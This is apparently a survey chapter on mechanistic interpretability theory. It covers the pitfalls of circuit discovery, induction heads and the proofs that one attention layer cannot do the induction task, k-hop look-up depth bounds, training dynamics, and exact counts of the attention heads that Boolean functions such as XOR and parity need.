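Suppose the gender neuron is $-3$ for "man" and $3$ for "woman", while the value along the number direction is $-1$ for both, since both are singular. An experimenter replaces the "man" state's component along the diagonal between the two directions with the "woman" state's component. The number value rises from $-1$ to $2$, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The model has no rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, but this experiment makes it seem to have one.

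Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found examples in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the imagined model, swapping the gender neuron alone would reveal the mistake, because the verb would not change. In a real model, the experimenter may not know which two directions to separate. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient to establish a claim about an algorithm, even with linear maps.

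### Reading information from a bracket-matching model

Interpretability researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a hidden vector. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the transformer's answers may not depend on it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) examined this difference in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using transformers with two layers and one head per layer. They trained the transformers on balanced strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a transformer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

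Probes could recover the nesting depth at each position and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. But on harder versions of the task, with more bracket types or deeper nesting, removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention to the most recent open bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position reduced it by about one point.

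The model mainly looks up one earlier position, but a researcher who relied on probes might conclude that it counts depth and try to prove a theorem about counting. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, and found that the depth and distance directions do help determine where the second layer attends. Whether a model "uses" a quantity can therefore depend on where the experimenter intervenes.

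In these models, the attention pattern correctly indicated the mechanism, because almost all of the second layer's attention at a closing bracket went to its partner. But Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, proved that a transformer can solve a bracket task of this kind even if the attention in one layer looks almost random. They also found that ordinary training reaches very different solutions. Inspecting a single head or weight matrix can therefore mislead, even when the correct procedure for the task is well known.

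### Which circuit the search returns

Finding the smallest circuit is hard. A network with only 50 connections has $2^{50}$ subsets of connections, more than a quadrillion. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied versions of this search problem for MLPs and proved that many are intractable in the worst case. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, but no one can count on an efficient method that always finds the smallest circuit.

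As a shortcut, practical methods estimate how much each connection affects the output, average the estimates over a set of prompts and keep the connections that score highest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuit depends on these steps. Even when computed exactly, a connection's effect in GPT-2 small varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

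They then resampled the prompts and repeated the whole search. Across three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared on average only 56% of the connections found in either. Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a task about completing a range of years. The reported overlap implies that they shared only three connections. Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this measure of faithfulness gave no reason to prefer either one.

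Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. Some of the instability may come from small samples or crude approximations, and better methods could reduce it. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 resamplings.

Comparing circuits between models adds further choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in the proof language Lean. They kept the models and tasks fixed and varied only the analysis. When they compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, the circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The overlap looked much higher when they compared the ten top-scoring attention heads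 in each model, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

One finding was that some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in a sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the simpler ones. This kind of claim about what components do, supported by an intervention, may be a better basis for a theorem than a list of heads.

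### Claims that cover more than one model

If many circuits and algorithms fit equally well, researchers can claim a whole class of them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test of whether two models share an interpretation doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm:

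1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact.
2. Check whether each model's hidden vectors are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, ignoring differences that a linear map can remove.
3. Repeat this many times. The score is 1 if a model's own variant is closer only half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

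Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. On the name-completion task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had also found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

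This is promising, but the procedure requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so an error in circuit discovery can affect the score. The answer also depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Still, a class is enough for an expressibility theorem, and a lower bound does not depend on the choice of circuit.

A class of algorithms still needs a stated input domain. For example, the network that copies its inputs and adds them all at once can be extended from three numbers to $n$. An experimenter can then test for the running total after $i$ numbers by swapping along the direction with $i$ ones followed by $n - i$ zeros, a formula that covers every $n$. Gradient descent on three-number inputs would find a direction for three numbers but no general formula, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't connect the map at one length to the map at the next.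 To get a theorem, a researcher has to supply that connection and prove that it holds. Without it, an accurate claim would have to specify the lengths at which the match has passed its tests.

Extending a finding to other models raises a separate problem, because models that do the same thing may differ in many other ways. Even the number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out. Trott proposes five kinds of property that a finding might share across models:

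- Function: some head in each model does the same job.
- Development: the head appears at a similar point in training.
- Position: it sits at a similar depth.
- Relation: it interacts with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: its weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

To try out the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads developed very consistently, emerging after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position varied more between runs, and especially between model sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not establish their function.

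Trott's categories also help identify which parts of a finding a theorem could include. A theorem can state function and relation directly, for example by describing a head that copies the previous token and a later head that reads the copy. Position matters to an expressibility theorem or a lower bound only through the order and number of layers, and development is relevant to claims about learnability. Trott considers induction heads a particularly good candidate for generalisation. They occur in models of many sizes, develop in similar ways and work with a head that attends to the previous token.

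## Induction heads and the proof that one layer is not enough

Induction heads are the most complete case so far of a circuit finding that led to a theorem. Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in a small trained model in 2021. Less than three years later, theorists proved that no one-layer transformer can perform the same task on long inputs unless it is very large.

### The circuit on six tokens

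Suppose a two-layer model reads "one red fox met one red", with each word as one token. The circuit should raise the probability of "fox", because "fox" came after "red" the first time. It needs one head in each layer.

The first-layer head attends, at every position, to the position just before it and copies that token into the residual stream. Each position then holds its own token and a mark that records the previous one:

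| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | one | red | fox | met | one | red |
| Mark | – | one | red | fox | met | one |

The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 6 its query is "red", which it compares with the marks, not the tokens. Only position 3 has the mark "red", so the head attends there and copies that position's token, "fox".

The same steps are visible in the matrices. If the first head attends only to the preceding position, it adds $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_{j-1}$ to the residual stream at position $j$. Leaving aside what it adds to the query, the second head's score for position $j$ is

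$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; x_i^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

The second term produces the induction behavior because it is large when the token before position $j$ is the same as the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head enters the key of another.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested this account of induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless on such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The paper also checked the heads' weights. A matrix that maps every token to itself has positive eigenvalues, and the matrices for matching and copying had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the model's induction heads.

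### Evidence from 34 language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same behaviour in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

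In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4. Induction heads appeared during the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. One-layer models showed neither change.

Since that is only a correlation, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In an ordinary first layer, the score for a position depends on the token there and on the current token, so it cannot reflect what came just before. They let each head blend in the preceding key, replacing $k_j$ with

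$$s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1. One-layer models with these "smeared" keys did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

The strongest evidence came from ablations in small attention-only models, where almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues considered their ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they had none for their large models. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore rested on correlation and analogy.

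Later ablations narrowed that claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The two groups overlapped little, and the function-vector heads mattered more for learning a task from a few examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same in three further models, but in those models induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Olsson and colleagues measured that difference and seem to have been right about it, but they seem to have overestimated the role of induction heads in in-context learning generally.

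### Turning the behaviour into a task

A theorem needs a task with one correct answer for every input. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the output at position $i$ of a string $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ as

$$\tau_i = \sigma_{j+1}, \quad \text{where } j \text{ is the last position before } i \text{ with } \sigma_j = \sigma_i,$$

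and as a special symbol $\bot$ if the current token has not occurred before. This settles points that the circuit finding left open. The match must be exact, the most recent occurrence counts, and the answer must be right on every string, whereas Olsson and colleagues only required a head to make the right token more likely.

Two layers are enough. If there are at most $n$ different symbols, a constant number of heads, a constant width and on the order of $\log n$ bits per number suffice, by constructions that go back to Bietti and colleagues (2023). It may seem odd that a fixed width can distinguish $n$ symbols, but precision can make up for width. For example, one can place the symbols at equal distances around a circle, so that each is a pair of numbers:

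1. The first head copies the preceding symbol's pair into an empty slot, as a mark.
2. The second head scores each position by the dot product of the current symbol with the mark, plus a tiny bonus for later positions, and multiplies the total by a large constant.
3. It copies the symbol and the mark from the winning position. The output step returns the symbol if the mark equals the current token, and $\bot$ if not.

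The dot product is 1 for a match and at most $\cos(2\pi/n)$ otherwise. For $n = 1{,}000$ these differ by 0.00002, so the constant has to grow roughly as $n^3 \log n$ to keep the attention on the right position. Numbers of that size still take only on the order of $\log n$ bits. But a trained head's weights do not grow with the input, so the construction follows the same steps as the trained circuit with different weights.

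*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) also proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs can do the task. The first layer needs only relative positions, and the second needs only the similarity between tokens. Elhage and colleagues found the same division between layers.

### How many bits one layer can pass on

Sanford and colleagues proved that if a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the induction task on strings of length $n$, then

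$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

meaning that $hmp$ is at least some fixed fraction of $n$. This holds even with only three symbols. Since two layers need only on the order of $\log n$, the gap is exponential.

The proof uses a standard communication problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a position from 1 to $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must name the bit at his position in her string. The message needs at least $k$ bits. With fewer, two different strings would share a message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at a position where they differ.

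Sanford and colleagues showed that any one-layer transformer that solves the induction task gives Alice and Bob a way to solve INDEX. Suppose Alice has 1011 and Bob has the number 3. Together they define the string

$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;0\;\mathbf{0}\;\;?\;\mathbf{1}\;\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?$$

The bold symbols are Alice's bits. Bob fills the slot before each bit. He puts a question mark before the third bit and zeros before the others. The string always ends in a question mark, and the correct final output is the symbol that followed the previous question mark, which is Alice's third bit.

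At the last position, each head computes a weighted average that splits into two parts:

$$\frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

Here $Z_A$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over Alice's positions, and $A$ is the same sum with each term multiplied by its value vector. $B$ and $Z_B$ cover the remaining positions. The query comes from the final question mark, which never changes, so Alice can compute $A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she sends the $m$ numbers in $A/Z_A$ and the number $\log Z_A$, all rounded to $3p$ binary places. Bob combines them with $B$ and $Z_B$, runs the rest of the model and reads off the answer. The message is a constant times $hmp$ bits long and must have at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

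The argument fails for two layers because the previous-token head writes Bob's symbols onto Alice's positions before the second layer computes its scores, so Alice can no longer work out $A$ alone. Smeared keys have the same effect within a single layer, which fits the finding that one-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning.

The theorem covers a much wider class of models than the ones that inspired it. It allows any position encoding, different weights for each input length, and any function applied separately at each position before or after attention, including MLPs and layer normalisation.

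The proof has to limit the layer's size, because a large enough layer can solve the task by brute force. With a width of $n$, one head can copy the whole input into a single vector, one slot per token, and a powerful enough MLP can then look up the answer.

For example, one layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small has 12 heads with 64 values each. Suppose it uses 16-bit numbers. Alice sends 65 numbers per head. If each number takes $5p = 80$ bits, to leave room for digits before the binary point, the message has $12 \times 65 \times 80 = 62{,}400$ bits. The layer must fail on some string once $n$ exceeds about 125,000.

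That is far beyond the 8,192-token context of Olsson and colleagues' small models, which also had 12 heads and a width of 768. The theorem does not explain why their one-layer models never formed induction heads. In the attention-only models, the restriction to pairs of tokens explains it. In the models with MLPs, the brute-force solution may exist but be too complicated for a realistic MLP to implement or for training to find.

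Communication arguments give almost exact answers in some cases. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) considers a one-layer transformer with one head and one-dimensional values deciding whether two $m$-bit strings are equal. For one input format, $\lceil m/2\rceil - 1$ bits of precision are too few and $\lceil m/2\rceil + 1$ are enough. Infinite precision needs other methods, and *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) mentions one that gives one-layer lower bounds for some other tasks.

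In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) extended the INDEX argument to graphs. Their prompt lists the edges of a graph with $N$ nodes, each as a source followed by a target, and then names a node with exactly one outgoing edge. Finding that edge's target is an induction task. On graphs with about $N^2$ edges, one layer needs a size $hmp$ of order $N^2$. Two layers with $hmp$ of order $N \log N$ can perform a complete depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up. The first layer only copies the preceding token, as in the 2021 circuit.

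This size limits how much information any one position can receive from an attention layer. Ma and Sojoudi claim no saving in parameters or running time. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them.

### Other mechanisms and looser matches

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second induction mechanism, which doesn't require marking each token with its predecessor. An earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The lower bound also applies to this circuit, because the bound doesn't depend on which mechanism the model uses.

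Approximate matching is harder to capture in a theorem. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also matched words across English, French and German, and one that picked out earlier lines with the same pattern, placing about 65% of its attention on correct positions. A theorem about such heads would need to define similarity, which the induction task does not do. The lower bound still applies to a model that matches approximately if it also copies exactly whenever an exact match exists, but the two-layer construction does not explain how the model finds a translation.

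Inferring a lower bound from an observed circuit can also fail. In the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied, GPT-2 small uses heads in several layers, one after another. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task with six names and a fixed template. A one-layer model with two heads always answered correctly. The first head adds both names to the prediction, and the second adds the correct name and subtracts the repeated one, so the wrong name roughly cancels out. A model with only one head could not distinguish the correct name from the repeated one.

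This version has only 60 possible inputs, all of which the model saw in training, so it is much easier than completing English sentences. But it shows that the number of layers in a trained model's circuit need not match the number the task requires. For induction, the two-layer circuit suggested the right bound, but establishing that bound still took a separate proof.

### Chains of look-ups

An induction head does one look-up, but some tasks need a chain of them. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define $k$-hop induction as repeating this look-up $k$ times. In the string "c d b c a b a", the last "a" leads to the "b" that followed the previous "a". That "b" leads to the "c" that followed the previous "b", and that "c" leads to "d". The answers for one, two and three hops are b, c and d.

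The depth required grows much more slowly than the number of hops. Sanford and colleagues constructed a transformer that computes $k$ hops with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, one head per layer and constant width. It computes the hops from all positions at once. After two layers, every position holds a pointer one hop back. In the next layer, each position attends to the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there, which gives a pointer two hops back. Each further layer doubles the distance, to four hops, then eight. In the example, position 7 points to 6 and position 6 points to 4, so one more layer gives position 7 a pointer to 4.

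Trained models seem to learn something similar. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens. Models with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers in the construction. The theory predicted this mechanism before anyone looked for it, though attention patterns alone are weaker evidence than ablations.

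C-RASP, the counting language in the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues, wrongly predicts that $k$-hop induction is hard. Their small transformers learned the task and also worked on longer inputs. C-RASP cannot look up a position by content, and Altabaa and colleagues proved that it needs exponential size for a look-up task that softmax attention solves efficiently.

The argument that logarithmic depth is necessary depends on an unproved conjecture. Sanford and colleagues showed that networks of machines with limited memory can simulate a transformer in a number of communication rounds proportional to the transformer's depth. Under a widely used conjecture, such machines need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to tell one cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$. If the conjecture is true, transformers need depth of order $\log k$, provided that $k$ grows as a power of the input length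 (at most its square root) and the number of heads times the width stays well below $k$.

Architectures that work step by step lose the advantage of doubling. A recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size memory, needs either $k$ layers or a width of order $N/k^6$. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate tokens needs either at least $k$ of them or a size $hmp$ of order $N/k^6$. These bounds do not assume the conjecture, but they are only useful for short chains in very long inputs. For example, when $k = 10$ and $N$ is one million, $N/k^6$ is 1. Two common families of faster attention have similar limits. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes another that keeps logarithmic depth with a width that grows more slowly than the input.

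Chen, Peng and Wu (2025) proved depth bounds for ordinary transformers without the conjecture. According to *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026), their proof replaces Alice and Bob with $L+2$ players who hold successive parts of the input and exchange limited messages over $L$ rounds, with one round per layer. Their chains are harder than $k$-hop because the steps also depend on a separate input that comes last. Earlier positions cannot see this input, so they cannot combine steps in advance.

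*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the method and proves that $L-1$ layers of full attention cannot compute a chain of $L$ such steps, even with a huge number of added linear-attention layers, which take less compute. But the inputs in the proof can be as long as $(hmp)^{4 \cdot 16^L}$. For $L = 3$ and $hmp = 10{,}000$, that is a number with more than 65,000 digits, so the result is theoretical and places no limit on real models.

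### Counting what came next

In real text, a word may have several continuations, and a good prediction reflects how often each has occurred. Theorists study this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last $k$ symbols. If the model has to infer the probabilities from the sequence itself, a natural method is to find every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ symbols and count what followed. For $k = 1$, this is induction, except that the model averages over what followed every match instead of copying what followed the latest one.

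Earlier constructions for general $k$ needed either $k$ heads in a two-layer model (Nichani et al., 2024) or a third layer (Rajaraman et al., 2024). *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for every $k$. For $S$ symbols and sequences of length $T$, its construction has width $6S+3$, and using on the order of $\log T + k$ bits per number keeps the error to order $1/T$.

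The first head now has to mark each position with the previous $k$ symbols in order. It does this by giving the symbol $i$ places back a weight proportional to $3^i$. With $k = 2$, the mark consists of 25% of the preceding symbol and 75% of the one before it. The query at the end of the sequence must have the same form but cover the current symbol and the one before it. Previous constructions used an extra head or an extra layer to build this query.

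The new construction uses the MLP instead. The oldest symbol in a mark always has more than two thirds of the weight, so a ReLU neuron with a threshold of one half can identify it. The MLP removes that symbol, adds the current one and rescales the result. The second head then attends to the positions whose marks equal the query and averages the symbols there. When $k = 1$, the MLP is barely needed, which may be why the circuit was so clear in attention-only models.

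The average is only approximate, because a softmax head with finite scores also gives some attention to positions that do not match. A model trained on chains with $k = 3$ had similar attention patterns. In its first layer, the weights rose over the previous three positions and fell to zero beyond them.

### How training forms the circuit

None of these constructions shows that training will find the circuit, which is a claim of type D. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves such a result only for $k = 1$. In a simplified version of the model, gradient descent reaches a loss that approaches the best possible as the sequence gets longer. But the proof fixes most of the model in advance, and training adjusts only how the first layer weights positions and then, in a separate stage, one number that sets how sharply the second layer attends. Ma and Sojoudi prove a comparable result for graph search,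 where a two-layer model learns the algorithm from suitably chosen examples and applies it to new graphs.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) allow all the attention scores and the output matrix to change together. They prove that if the weights start in a certain small subspace, following the average gradient keeps them there. For a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer, the subspace has 28 dimensions, each corresponding to a simple action such as "attend to the previous position". The proof assumes that token embeddings are orthogonal and that the value matrices are fixed. In experiments, ordinary training also moved the weights towards the subspace, but the theorem does not cover this.

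In their experiments, nearly all the learning took place along four of the 28 dimensions. Three make up the induction circuit: attend to the previous token, match the current token to the marks, and copy the result. The fourth memorises which token usually follows which, as "Turing" follows "Alan". It is the easiest to learn and comes first, and it then slows down the other three, because examples that the model already predicts correctly produce almost no gradient. Musat and colleagues proved that the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

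$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual continuation. If these are 10% and 20%, the circuit gets only 28% of the gradient it would otherwise have. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large.

This gives a reason why the statistics of the data affect when induction heads appear. It also fits a result about real training data in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). The induction heads appeared suddenly, but the samples that contributed most to them were spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in the critical window masked. Their sudden appearance therefore does not seem to need a sudden change in the data.

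With more layers, training can lead to any of several induction circuits. A three-layer model with one head per layer can put the two steps of induction in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues found that the initial weights determine which circuit forms, sometimes in unexpected ways. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to form only if a component of the circuit in layers 2 and 3 also started out large, probably because the circuit in layers 2 and 3 inhibited the one in layers 1 and 3.

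## How many attention heads a function needs

The induction circuit led to a theorem about layers, and another observation in a toy model led to an exact theorem about attention heads. The model was a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). A linear probe for parity did poorly on the output of any single head, but almost perfectly on the outputs of all the heads combined. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked whether training had merely happened to spread the computation over several heads, or whether no choice of weights would let a single head do it.

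### Counting heads and nothing else

To answer this, they studied a model with one attention layer, no MLP and no layer normalisation. The input is $n$ bits followed by a fixed query token, such as "=". Each input vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. At the query token, the model sums its heads' output vectors, takes a weighted sum of the entries of the result, and outputs 1 if this score exceeds a threshold. Width and precision are unlimited.

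The head complexity $H^*(f)$ of a function $f$ is the smallest number of heads for which some choice of weights computes $f$ correctly on all $2^n$ inputs. The weights may differ for each $n$.

### One head is a ratio of two linear functions

The matrices inside a head make $H^*$ hard to work with directly. Viswanathan and colleagues found an equivalent but much simpler description. It works because any function of a single bit is linear, since a straight line can pass through any two points.

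Let $x_i$ be the bit at position $i$. A single head always has the same query because the query token never changes.

1. The attention score of position $i$ has the form $\kappa_i + a x_i$. The number $a$ is the same at every position, because changing a bit from 0 to 1 always adds the same vector to the input.
2. Before normalisation, the attention weight is $e^{\kappa_i + a x_i} = \rho_i \alpha^{x_i}$, with $\rho_i = e^{\kappa_i}$ and $\alpha = e^a$. Since $x_i$ is 0 or 1, this equals $\rho_i\,(1 + (\alpha - 1)x_i)$, which is linear in $x_i$.
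3. With all the head's attention on position $i$, the head would add some amount $m_i + \beta x_i$ to the final score. Multiplying this by the attention weight gives another function of the single bit $x_i$, so the product is linear too.
4. Softmax attention divides the sum of these products by the sum of the weights. The query token adds a constant to each sum.

The head therefore contributes a ratio of two linear functions of the bits, and the score of a model with $H$ heads is

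$$S(x) = c + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{A_h \cdot x + b_h}{C_h \cdot x + d_h},$$

where every denominator is positive on every input.

A head can only produce ratios in which the entries of $C_h$ are all positive, all negative or all zero, because changing any bit from 0 to 1 multiplies its attention weight by the same factor $\alpha$. If they are all zero, the entries of $A_h$ must follow the same rule. Viswanathan and colleagues proved that these are the only restrictions. $H$ heads can produce any $H$ ratios that satisfy them, all at once and from the same embeddings, with a width of $4H$. Head complexity is therefore the number of such ratios that a function needs.

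One head computes exactly the functions that compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, such as AND, OR and majority. Since $D$ is positive, the score $c + N/D$ has the same sign as $cD + N$, which is linear, so every function one head computes has this form. Conversely, any linear function divided by $1 + x_1 + \dots + x_n$ is an allowed ratio with the same sign, so one head can compute all of them.

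### XOR takes two heads

XOR, which is parity on two bits, is not a function of this kind. Viswanathan (2026), in *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR*, had already shown this in a blog post in April. Every linear function $L$ of two bits satisfies

$$L(0,0) + L(1,1) = L(0,1) + L(1,0).$$

If the sign of $L$ gave XOR, the right side would be positive and the left side would not. The argument does not depend on width or precision, so increasing either would not help.

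Two heads are enough. Let $t = x_1 + x_2$ and take the score

$$-1 - \frac{3.75}{t+1} + \frac{8.75}{t+2}.$$

| Input | $t$ | First head | Second head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −3.750 | 4.375 | −0.375 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | −1.875 | 2.917 | 0.042 |
| 11 | 2 | −1.250 | 2.188 | −0.063 |

To produce the first fraction, one head gives the query token and each 0 an unnormalised weight of 1, and each 1 a weight of 4. The total weight is $3t + 3$, so the query token receives a share of $1/(3t+3)$. The head reads the value −11.25 at the query token and zero at the bits. The other head uses weights of 2 for the query token, 1 for each 0 and 3 for each 1, and reads the value 8.75 at the query token. Each 1 in the input reduces the query token's share of attention, but at a different rate in each head. As a result, subtracting the constant 1 from the sum of the two contributions gives a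 positive score only when exactly one bit is 1. The blog post has a more intuitive construction in which one head attends to 0s and the other to 1s, so that both respond strongly only when the bits differ.

The theorem does not apply directly to the modular-addition model, whose tokens are numbers instead of bits. But the same argument works if the probe reads the output at a fixed final token. If two possible first numbers and two possible second numbers give four sums whose labels form the XOR pattern, a linear probe on one head must get at least one of the four wrong. The architecture therefore prevents a linear probe from reading the label perfectly from one head. This does not explain why the probe did so poorly, because the argument allows it to be right on three of the four sums.

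### From heads to the degree of a polynomial

For more than one head, we multiply the score by all $H$ denominators. Since they are positive, this preserves the sign and gives a polynomial in the bits of degree at most $H$. The threshold degree of a function is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the function's value on every input, so a function needs at least as many heads as its threshold degree. This bound is useful because theorists have studied threshold degree since the 1960s and know its value for many functions.

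The bound is not always exact. Viswanathan and colleagues give a function of ten bits with threshold degree 2 that needs at least three heads. Write the bits as two groups of five signs, $s_1, \dots, s_5$ and $t_1, \dots, t_5$, with $+1$ for the bit 0 and $-1$ for the bit 1. The function is 1 when

$$Q = \Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j t_j\Big) - 3\sum_i s_i t_i$$

is positive. $Q$ is quadratic and never zero, so the threshold degree is at most 2. It is not 1, because fixing eight of the bits in a certain way leaves XOR or its opposite on the other two.

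Two heads cannot produce every quadratic polynomial. Write a two-head score as $c + N_1/D_1 + N_2/D_2$. Multiplying it by both denominators gives

$$D_2\,(N_1 + c\,D_1) + D_1 N_2,$$

which is a sum of only two products of linear functions. Arrange the coefficients of the terms $s_i t_j$ in a 5-by-5 table. Each product contributes a table of rank at most 2, so the whole table has rank at most 4. But suppose that $t_j$ is $-1$ and the other four $t$'s are $+1$. Then $Q = 6s_j$, so the answer depends only on $s_j$. To be right in all five such cases, and when all the signs in a group flip, the table needs rank 5.

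At the other extreme, $2^n - 1$ heads are enough for any function of $n$ bits. The sum $x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3 + \cdots$ gives each input its own number, and a constant plus one suitable fraction for each nonzero number can match any set of answers. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that most functions need nearly this many heads. The behaviour of a model with $k$ heads depends on only about $kn$ numbers, however wide the model is, so models with $k$ heads can compute at most $2^{O(kn^2)}$ different functions. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions of $n$ bits, so almost all of them need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. This counting argument does not identify any of these functions, and finding a natural example that needs exponentially many heads is an open problem.

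### An exact count for symmetric functions

A function is symmetric if its value depends only on how many of its input bits are 1. Viswanathan and colleagues proved that the head complexity and threshold degree of such a function both equal the number of times its value changes as the number of ones rises from 0 to $n$.

As the number of ones in the input increases, the output of majority changes once, so one head is enough at any input length. The output of "exactly three ones out of ten" changes twice, at three ones and again at four, so it needs two heads. The output of parity changes with each additional one, so it needs $n$ heads for an input of length $n$.

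The proof of the lower bound averages the score's polynomial over all orderings of the bits. The signs stay correct because the function is symmetric. The averaged polynomial depends only on the number of ones, $t$, and its degree is still at most $H$. It must cross zero wherever the answer changes, and a polynomial of degree $H$ has at most $H$ zeros, so the answer can change at most $H$ times as $t$ increases.

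The construction starts with a polynomial in $t$ that crosses zero halfway between consecutive counts that have different answers. Dividing it by $(t+1)(t+2)\cdots(t+H)$ and splitting the result into partial fractions gives one fraction for each head. The XOR score above came from $-(t-0.5)(t-1.5)$ divided by $(t+1)(t+2)$.

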